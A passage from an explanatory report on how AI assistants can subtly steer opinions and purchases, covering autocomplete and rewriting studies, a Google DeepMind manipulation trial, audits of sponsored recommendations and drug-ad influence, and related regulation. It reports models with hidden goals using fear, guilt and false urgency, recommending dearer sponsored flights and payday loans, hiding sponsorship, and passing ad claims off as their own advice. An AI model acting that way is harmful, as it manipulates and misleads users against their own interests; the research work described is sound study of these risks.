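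The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of writers who accepted no suggestions. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to change their opinions, although people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest. The researchers do not know why the suggestions worked. Writers may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or the suggested arguments may have been the easiest to remember when they took the survey.

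The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes one participant who began a sentence on the death penalty with "In my view", which the AI continued with an argument that the punishment violates the American constitution. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's stayed the same.

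Few people noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. Velez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies with more encouraging results. One found that AI persuades less when people perceive it as politically biased, and the other found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people.

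The half-point shift is about as large as the 0.49-point shift that Velez and colleagues measured on their own five-point scale after an open conversation. The issues and participants were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is strong evidence that influence can be effective without being open. However, the autocomplete experiments made everyone write about a political question and measured opinions soon afterwards. Nobody knows whether the shift would last for weeks, or how often people write about such questions in ordinary life.

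Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is true of a very close election, but a half-point shift on a scale about the death penalty is much less than a change of vote.

### Posts that an AI has rewritten

A writing tool can also influence people who never use it, by changing what they read. Suppose someone writes a post saying that AI might be useful in schools and asks a tool to improve it. If the tool returns an enthusiastic call to transform education with AI, the writer's followers see a stronger opinion than the writer holds. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how common such changes are and how far they might spread.

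The researchers asked nine models to rewrite human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics as better posts while preserving the original meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to every topic in one collection except atheism. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) reports that the models pushed posts towards gun control, the legalisation of marijuana and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

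Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because their training data overlap. A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of its edits. When asked directly about atheism, the models expressed positive views, but their edits made other people's posts on the subject more negative.

To estimate the effect on a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of how opinions spread. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of her original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions she sees from others, with weight 1 − λ. A high λ means that she is stubborn. The AI changes each opinion x before others see it, to

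f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the position that the AI pulls towards, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence one another equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

shift = B × (1 − λ)/(1 − (1 − λ)m)

where B is the average change that the AI makes to people's original opinions in a single round of editing.

Suppose that the average opinion is 0.4, that the AI pulls posts towards 0.8 with m = 0.9, and that λ = 0.3. One round of editing changes the average post by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The long-run shift is 0.04 × 0.7/0.37, or about 0.076, nearly twice as much. This is the persistence formula d/(1 − r), where d = 0.028 is the part of the change that readers absorb in the first round and r = 0.63 is the share of a shift that survives being edited and passed on. The bias builds up because readers whose opinions have shifted write their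 own posts, which the AI then edits.

The researchers also ran simulations on the connections between about 80,000 Twitter users, using the changes Gemma had made to posts. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were easily influenced and opinion was almost evenly divided, which is also when a shift matters most for a vote.

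The measured bias in the edits is solid evidence, but the 8.9 figure comes from a simulation. Simulated users who adopt the AI accept every edit and discuss only the topic. Real users may reject edits that overstate their views, and most of what their friends see about abortion comes from other sources. LinkedIn had offered a similar tool for more than two years but withdrew it around the time the research appeared.

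A platform can also introduce bias through the instructions it gives a chatbot. X has a button that asks the chatbot Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from its published instructions and applied it to 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Of the claims in Grok's explanations of pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority of the claims supported the position and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced most of the difference to one instruction, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The instruction doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have expected this result.

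### Everyday tools with political effects

Someone who lets an AI finish her sentences or polish her posts is using an everyday service that also influences her opinions. Comparing everyday steering only with openly persuasive chatbots leaves out this influence. Biased writing tools reach many people, lean in the same direction and mostly go unnoticed, which are the features that were supposed to make everyday steering dangerous.

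Because the two risks overlap, evidence for one can also be evidence for the other. If a company can bias product recommendations without losing users, it can probably bias political suggestions in the same way. A rule requiring companies to disclose changes to their hidden instructions would make both kinds of bias easier to discover.

The subject still affects how quickly influence leads to harm. Someone asking which vacuum cleaner to buy is usually about to spend money, while someone writing about the death penalty may never vote on it.

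## One experiment across politics, finance and health

Active persuasion in the e-book experiment changed about 39 in every 100 choices. In the study by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income changed about 21 in every 100 answers. The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't show that purchases are nearly twice as easy to influence as political opinions. Readers picked a free book that they could keep, while voters answered a survey question and nothing depended on their answer. The e-book experiment compared the persuasive bookseller with a search page, and Velez and colleagues compared the political chat with a chat about autumn. The studies also used different models.

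Much of the research on AI persuasion is hard to compare because studies use different models and measure different outcomes. The seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their outcomes included compliance in a quiz, support for a policy and people's opinions of how effective a message was. The choice of outcome matters even within one study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes in attitude did not predict signatures. Using the same model and procedure for several topics removes many of these differences.

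### The Google DeepMind trial

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues, reports nine parallel studies that tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about a topic. About a third learned by turning over cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

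In the explicit steering group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the non-explicit group, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

Participants then had two chances to act on their opinion, one of which involved money. The amounts in the table are for Americans.

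| Subject | Opinion | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as ending federal funding of public broadcasters | Sign a petition | Donate some or all of a $3 bonus |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest an extra $1 bonus in the chosen strategy |
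| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer for sleep, digestion or inflammation | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up some or all of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations that would receive the donations. One sleep supplement worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects.

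The trial counted two kinds of change in opinion. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. A belief counted as flipped if someone who leaned the other way changed sides.

### Politics in the middle

The next table compares explicit steering with the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

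| Subject | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

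The model was clearly better than the cards at changing opinions about policy and finance, but in health it was clearly better only for flipped beliefs. It clearly increased petition signing in politics and investment in finance. The other effects on behaviour could be due to chance.

Finance also differs clearly from politics on both measures of belief. The intervals for flipped beliefs overlap slightly, but a rough calculation from them suggests the odds ratio in finance is 1.1 to 2.4 times that in politics. The gap between politics and health is barely large enough to rule out chance. The three subjects don't differ clearly on either kind of action, so the odds ratios of 1.52 and 1.25 in finance are weak evidence that financial behaviour is easier to influence.

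The effect on opinions was therefore larger for politics than for one of the everyday subjects, finance and health, and smaller than for the other, which is a problem for any claim about everyday advice as a whole. An estimate of total harm needs a separate figure for the shift in choices in each subject, because a figure from investment advice could be far too high for advice about sleep.

The trial also tests only part of the claim that hidden everyday steering matters more than open political persuasion. The model's goal was hidden in all three topics, so the results allow a comparison between topics but not between hidden and open influence.

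### How persuasive the cards were

The odds ratios depend on the cards as much as on the model, and the cards worked better in some subjects than in others. The table shows the percentage of people who changed their opinion or acted, first for the cards and then for explicit steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 47% → 56% | 17% → 49% | 58% → 59% |
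| Flipped belief | 31% → 49% | 35% → 65% | 46% → 55% |
| Action without money | 34% → 40% | 17% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Action with money | 12% → 15% | 52% → 62% | 10% → 11% |

The model strengthened beliefs less often in finance than in the other two subjects. The odds ratio of 4.76 is so high because the finance cards hardly worked. Beliefs about finance may have been harder to strengthen because doing so meant concentrating money in one fund. Someone with 60% in the risky fund had to raise that to 80%, which a cautious investor might refuse to do even after hearing a good argument. Flipped beliefs are better evidence that finance is easier to influence, since finance had both the highest percentage of them and the highest odds ratio.

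Both the model and the cards flipped more beliefs in health than in politics. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards. The scoring was also slightly more generous in health, where ending exactly at the midpoint counted as a flip, while in politics people had to cross it.

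The trial had no group that received balanced information and no group that received none, so it can't show how much the cards themselves moved people. This matters because a one-sided set of reviews is closer to a slight tilt in everyday advice than a manipulative conversation is. The low odds ratios in health could mean that reviews strongly affect which supplement people prefer, or that people's preferences are weak and change easily whatever they read.

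The model may have been worse at discussing health than finance or politics. Under explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge of health at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for finance and 4.4 for politics, and found it most repetitive on health. Under non-explicit steering, it strengthened beliefs about supplements significantly less often than the cards did (50% compared with 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, a model with weaker safeguards might be more persuasive about health. In the Chinese hospital experiment, access to a chatbot changed prescriptions and tests, which is another reason not to assume that health decisions are hard to influence.

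### Money and harm

The odds ratios for decisions about money make politics, finance and health look more alike than the percentages do. Compared with the cards, explicit steering persuaded an extra 10 people in 100 to invest, but fewer than 3 in 100 to donate and about 1 in 100 to pay for a supplement. With the cards as the control group, the persuasion rates are about 21% in finance, 3% in politics and between 1% and 2% in health.

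However, the three offers were very different. A donor was certain to lose the money, whereas an investor could double the dollar, keep it or lose half of it. If doubling and halving were equally likely, the investment would be worth $1.25 on average, so persuading someone to make it may have benefited them. The trial also seems to have counted anyone who invested in their own final strategy, even one that went against the model's advice. Some of the increase may therefore come from people feeling more confident after a conversation about investing.

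Asking to see an adviser is even harder to count as harm, since a professional might catch the model's bad advice. Signing a petition is not harmful in itself either. The trial therefore provides some evidence about the shift in choice but almost none about the loss per shifted choice, and ranking harms requires both.

### Manipulative language and success

For the policy conversations only, Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative cues, including false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

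More than three times as many replies contained a manipulative cue under explicit steering as under non-explicit steering, but the two were about equally persuasive on policy. Explicit steering strengthened 56% of beliefs and non-explicit steering 55%, and they flipped 49% and 46%. Neither difference was significant. In finance, explicit steering strengthened significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering, and in health it both strengthened and flipped more. There is no count of cues for finance or health, so we can't tell whether the manipulative language caused those differences.

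People changed their opinions less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt when a person was already resisting.

The counts are uncertain because a language model did the counting. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but it matched human judgements on only 57% of a set that included many borderline cases. The lack of a clear difference in persuasion does not depend on the exact counts, however. An assistant with a hidden goal can influence people without frightening them or making them feel guilty. Non-explicit steering also more closely resembles a company quietly favouring a product.

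### Differences between countries

The countries differed in the percentage of people who changed their opinion or acted, for all four outcomes in all three subjects. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. On policy and health, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often but were more likely to sign up for something or spend money. Judging by opinions alone would therefore have been misleading about how people in India would act.

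These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they show that participants in India behaved differently in the experiment as a whole, but not that AI persuades them more or less effectively. Indian participants also considered different policies and funds and received different bonuses. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about applying British or American figures to users elsewhere, especially since the seven studies in the meta-analysis also recruited mainly in English-speaking countries.

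### One session with high stakes

Each person in the trial had one session and gave a final opinion immediately afterwards, so the results don't measure how the number of sessions changes the effect. Akbulut and colleagues also did not try to add up effects over time. The ranking could change over a year if opinions about funds fade faster than opinions about policy, or if people ask about one subject far more often. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single paid conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which shows that one session can reveal little about ordinary use.

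The researchers also chose finance and health because decisions about them can have serious consequences. The trial included no minor decisions, such as choosing between two similar vacuum cleaners, so it can't show whether people are easier to influence when they think a decision is unimportant. The actual stakes in the trial, however, were no more than a few dollars. In Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

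### Other comparisons within one design

Sabour and colleagues also used one procedure for two subjects, purchases and personal dilemmas. They concluded that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, where 49.4% of all cases ended in a switch to a harmful option, compared with 32.2% in the dilemmas. But those percentages include conversations with the neutral agent, which also ended in harmful switches more often in finance.

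With the neutral agent as the baseline, the basic manipulative agent's effect is slightly larger in finance than in the dilemmas when measured in percentage points, but slightly smaller when measured as an odds ratio. The two effects are equal, at 0.68, on Cohen's h, which the researchers used to measure the gap between two percentages.

Finance looks worse when we count the good advice that people missed. People switched to the best option in 31.7% of financial cases with the neutral agent, compared with 5.3% with the manipulative agent. In the dilemmas, the figures were 28.2% and 11.7%. The study is too small to rank the domains reliably, but it shows that a biased assistant can do harm by withholding useful advice as well as by recommending something bad.

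The meta-analysis also compared topics, but it measured how much more persuasive AI was than humans. Topic alone made no significant difference, and the estimates for politics and health were almost the same. When the researchers also accounted for the type of model and whether people could reply to it, AI's advantage over humans was 0.22 standard deviations smaller in politics than in health. The Google DeepMind trial found the opposite order, but AI could outperform human persuaders by more in health even if health opinions were harder to change.

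The adjusted result is also fragile. It comes from a statistical model with six coefficients fitted to 12 estimates, and the researchers warn that the model may fit chance patterns. All four health estimates came from single messages, while four of the six political ones came from conversations, so the analysis could not cleanly separate the effect of topic from the effect of format. None of the seven studies tested advice about what to buy.

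## Audits of commercial bias in AI assistants and the rules that apply

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set up an assistant and measured how people responded to it. An audit instead measures what the assistant recommends. The auditor asks a model the same question many times, changes one detail, such as whether a product has a sponsor, and counts the recommendations. Because nobody acts on the answers, an audit measures how much that detail changes the advice but not how many people's decisions would change as a result.

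To estimate harm, we need to know both how much a payment changes an assistant's recommendations and how often those recommendations change what people buy. Suppose a payment raises the share of answers that recommend a certain vacuum cleaner from 30% to 40%, and one user in five buys a machine only because the assistant recommended it. The payment then shifts 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of purchases, the figure in the shopping example. An audit can measure the 10-point increase in recommendations, but finding out how many users follow them requires experiments with people.

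### Sponsored flights and payday loans

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on conflicts of interest, in which the best answer for the user is not the one that earns the company money. They classified the conflicts using a theory from linguistics, which holds that people in a conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the other person needs and no more. An assistant that brings up a sponsored product nobody asked about gives too much information, and one that leaves out the price gives too little.

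In the main test, a user wanted a flight, and the assistant could recommend either a sponsored flight or an otherwise equal unsponsored one at just over half the price. In other tests, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight, wanted help with a maths problem, or was in serious financial trouble.

| Behaviour | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Recommending the dearer sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83% |
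| Bringing up a sponsored flight when the user had asked to book another | GPT-5.1 94% |
| Describing that sponsored flight more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 95%, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never |
| Leaving out its price | 21% on average, Qwen 3 Next 24% |
| Leaving out that it was sponsored | 65% on average |
| Solving the maths problem but also promoting a paid study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Gemini 3 Pro 39%, Claude Opus 4.5 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
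| Recommending a high-cost payday lender | Claude Opus 4.5 at most 1%, every other model tested over 60% |

The researchers found no false statement about any flight's price, length or stopovers. A reviewer who only checked facts would have passed every answer, including those from Grok 4.1 Fast, which praised the sponsored flight almost every time. Since the researchers varied the sponsoring airline, honest descriptions should have favoured the sponsored flight at most half the time.

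Wu and colleagues also gave each user an occupation and circumstances that suggested wealth or hardship. Most models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthy. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for these users and fell by 9 points for poorer users, though the fall could be due to chance. Some models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight even to users who could not afford it. The average rate was 21% when the user could afford only the cheaper flight and 32% when the user could afford neither.

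To separate a model's concern for the user from its concern for the company, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the company's commission. They then fitted this equation to the answers:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ

Here cₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, cₙ the price of the non-sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The second term is the user's extra cost as a share of her wealth, with a minus sign because the sponsored flight costs more. An extra $300 is 30% of the wealth of someone with $1,000 but 0.3% for someone with $100,000. The third term is the commission in dollars. A high β means the model gives weight to the user's extra cost, a high γ means it responds to the commission, and a high α means it favours the sponsored flight whatever the amounts.

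Almost every model had a moderate or high α. Most also responded to the user's cost, but less consistently to the commission. The presence of a sponsorship therefore seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission, although a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time can hardly recommend it more often when the commission rises.

The models behaved this way because the researchers instructed them to promote the sponsors. The results show how models respond to such instructions, but not how often companies give them. Rewording the main instructions made no significant difference, so the behaviour does not depend on one particular wording. For payday loans, the researchers instructed the models to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit, and all but one model recommended them anyway.

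Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. This worked on many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini then recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that wants its assistant to put users first therefore has to test whether the instruction works.

A flight at twice the price could cost the user a few hundred dollars more, about 100 times the $3 in the shopping example. But the models usually gave the price, so a user who compared the two flights would notice the difference. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found that users can protect themselves quite easily by first asking for a neutral comparison table. They repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on the only two of the original 23 models they could still access. Asking for the table first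 reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the other two.

This effect is much larger than the effect labels had on readers in the e-book experiment, probably because the request changes the answer itself. But the request only helps people who think to make it, and someone who suspects nothing has no reason to. The difficulty of reaching the original models also suggests that audits go out of date quickly.

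### A drug advertisement in front of the question

An assistant can tilt its advice without being told to promote anything. In *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, Mahmud Omar and co-authors tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 cases written by doctors. In the main experiment, the model chose one of four drugs for a patient. Sometimes the case came just after a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid, that described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it.

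*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose a drug in 35% of answers without an advertisement for it and 47.6% with one. The researchers analysed 258,559 answers, so chance can't explain the difference. If we apply the persuasion rate formula to models instead of people, the advertisement changed about a fifth of the answers that would otherwise have named another drug.

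The average combines very different results across companies, as Jeannot (2026) describes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*. The advertisement raised the drug's share by more than 20 points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. In four combinations of model and drug, the share rose from 0% to 100%. These differences suggest that developers can prevent this tilt, or at least that it is not inevitable in language models.

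Readers would have had little chance of noticing the advertisement's influence, because only 29.9% of the models' free-text explanations mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers. A patient would read these claims as the assistant's own opinion, and the models expressed the same confidence either way.

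The medical harm was probably small, because the advertisements mostly moved choices between drugs that were all suitable for the patient and did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or inferior drugs. The main loss would be the difference in price, which insurers and governments often pay instead of the patient. Omar's team did not study whether the answers would change prescriptions, costs or anyone's health. Each conversation contained a single question, and the advertisement was in the text given to the model. If a product shows advertisements only to the user, the model may never receive them.

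### Favourite brands without a sponsor

A bias can help a company that hasn't paid for it. In a *Nature Health* study, researchers led by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University asked five models (ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 and MedGemma) to name three approved drugs for various conditions. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, reports that the models gave the same first choice in 97.5% of cases, even though each active ingredient was available in more than five approved products on average.

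The favoured products tended to appear at the top of Google's search results or to have their own Wikipedia article. The models neglected newer products and those that doctors prescribe most, and recommended some that were no longer on sale. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) also reports that in a simulation these choices substantially increased what patients, insurers or governments would pay.

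These were often alternatives with the same active ingredient, so a patient who took the more expensive brand would usually pay more without any harm to her health. The study is therefore one of the clearer examples of a real loss per changed choice, although the total again comes from a simulation. The link with visibility is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change a brand's visibility to see whether the recommendations followed. The models may have learned the names from the same web pages that make a brand prominent on Google.

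Sellers can also try to create this kind of visibility. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that when researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. All three conditions have links to stem cell treatment, which these providers sell to people with few other options. A family could lose thousands of dollars on a treatment that doesn't work.

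### What companies promise about advertising

By November 2026, companies such as OpenAI had begun putting advertising on their platforms, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026). When OpenAI announced its plans in January 2026, it promised that ads in ChatGPT would be labelled, stay separate from the answers and not influence them. It also said it would not show ads to users under 18 or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

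Other companies made different choices. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Google began placing advertisements in its search engine's AI answers in 2024, but said in January 2026 that it had no plans for them in the Gemini app.

OpenAI's policy gave health the same protection as politics, which suggests that companies worry about more than political influence. It left ordinary shopping open to advertisements, which is unsurprising because advertisers most want to appear there. If OpenAI keeps to the policy, the situation in the drug study should not arise in ChatGPT through paid advertisements, but it could still arise when an assistant searches the web and reads a page written by a drug company.

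Outsiders can partly test the promise that advertisements do not influence answers. An auditor could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertising and compare the recommendations, much as Omar and his co-authors did. But this audit would miss a subtler influence. If a company trained its next model to favour the kinds of answer that sell more advertising, both groups of accounts would get the same tilted advice.

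*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the question of whether a model might also bias its political answers towards a party that had paid the company, or towards the views of the company's owners. A promise about advertising covers only the bias a party has paid for.

### Laws against manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation by AI systems, whatever its subject. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if people then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and if this causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

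A tilt that costs each buyer $3 would almost certainly fail the last condition if a court considered each buyer separately. But the law also mentions harm to groups, and its preamble refers to harms that build up over time when discussing the exploitation of vulnerable people. A lawyer could therefore argue that $300 million spread over 100 million buyers is significant. The preamble also says, however, that common, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The law would be easier to apply to the payday loans, because a single loan can do a poor borrower serious financial damage. Applying it to sycophancy is harder, since a tilt that nobody chose is difficult to call purposeful.

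The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 sets a lower threshold. It bans practices that mislead the average consumer into a purchase she would not otherwise have made, even if they cause no significant harm. A later amendment forbids companies that provide search results from hiding paid placement. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result may be disputed, but a company whose assistant secretly put a sponsor's vacuum cleaner first would likely breach the general ban anyway. The directive covers only dealings between traders and consumers, so it does not protect voters from a party's propaganda.

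The European Commission reviewed these consumer rules in 2024 and estimated that unfair practices online cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That is about €18 for each person in the EU, several times the loss in the shopping example. The estimate covers practices such as manipulative interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and doesn't measure AI advice. But it shows that a regulator will add up losses too small for most people to complain about. The Commission plans to respond with a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative design and unfair personalisation.

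Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have had to carry a label and information about who paid for them. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but not shopping advice. High-risk systems are subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight.

In the United States, by contrast, the law tends to cover commercial steering more than political persuasion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive commercial practices, including deception by omission. Wu and colleagues suggest that concealing a sponsorship, as the models did 65% of the time on average, could break these rules. Under the FTC's unfairness policy, a small harm to many people can also count as substantial, which is the same argument for worrying about everyday steering. The agency has no comparable power over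 political persuasion, and the constitution's protection of free speech makes such power hard to create.

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case about Prime, its subscription service. The FTC alleged that Amazon had used manipulative screens to enrol people without their consent and had made it hard to cancel. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement included $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each.

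The case is a good precedent for punishing companies that cause small losses, but it rested on evidence that a case about AI advice would lack. Every unwanted subscription left a charge on someone's bank statement, and investigators could look at the screens customers had seen. A buyer whom an assistant steered to a slightly worse vacuum cleaner has no such record, and the assistant may have worded its advice differently for each user. To prove the bias, the FTC would need either the company's hidden instructions or an audit large enough to detect it.

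### Persuasion in AI safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. These frameworks focus on severe harm and have treated persuasion inconsistently. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as biological weapons. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle the problem through other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Anthropic's framework at that time had no threshold for persuasion.

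The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, reflects a view similar to Google DeepMind's. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models have to assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The description of harmful manipulation mentions large populations, people who cannot detect the influence, and damage to democracy. The first two fit everyday steering rather well. But the code covers risks with a large effect on society, so a developer assessing them is more likely to test whether its model can sway an election than whether it recommends one brand of painkiller over others.

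| Rule | Everyday advice | Political influence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned manipulation | Covered if significant harm is likely | Covered on the same condition |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Shopping advice not listed | Systems intended to influence votes listed |
| EU consumer law | Covered, with no minimum harm | Not covered |
| EU political advertising rules | Not covered | Covered |
| FTC rules on deception and unfairness | Covered | Mostly not covered |
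| OpenAI's advertising policy, January 2026 | No advertisements near health | No advertisements near politics |
| Google DeepMind's threshold, September 2025 | Only for high stakes and severe harm | Only for high stakes and severe harm |

On paper, political persuasion does not consistently get more oversight than commercial steering. The EU has more rules written specifically for politics, but consumer law in both Europe and the United States can cover hidden commercial bias that does each person only a little harm. Safety frameworks do focus more on political persuasion, because they look for severe harm from a single event and an election can produce it.

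The source of a bias may matter more to a regulator than its subject, because consumer law works best against a seller who pays for influence and hides it. No one has identified any payment behind the five models' bias toward well-known drug brands, and a chatbot that sides with its user in a quarrel with her sister isn't selling anything. Regulators could require developers to test for such biases and publish the results, as they already require carmakers to publish fuel consumption. They would first have to decide what counts as neutral advice. The cheaper of two drugs with the same active ingredient is a reasonable benchmark, but it is harder to define one for advice about a family quarrel.

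## Records of how people use AI assistants

To calculate a total from the results of audits and experiments, the loss model also requires the number of users and the number of decisions they ask for advice about. Estimates of both come from company logs, chat histories that users have given to researchers, and surveys.

### Users and messages

ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The December figure is 12 times the 100 million in the earlier examples. Just over 100 million users pay, so roughly nine in ten use it for free, which helps explain OpenAI's interest in advertising.

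People use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample excluded users who sent no messages in the first 28 days. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) notes that outside work, people mostly ask ChatGPT for information or clarification and less often use it to produce something.

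A subject's share of messages can be very different from its share of users. Health accounted for just over 5% of ChatGPT messages in January 2026, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). But EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* reports that about a quarter of regular users asked about health in a given week. If users averaged 40 messages a week, 5% would be an average of two health messages per user, or eight per user who asked about health. By July, more than 300 million people a week were asking health questions, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

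The share of messages is the better guide to total harm in shopping, because every changed purchase adds to the loss. But the share of users matters more in an election, because each voter has one vote no matter how often she asks an assistant about it.

### Shares by subject

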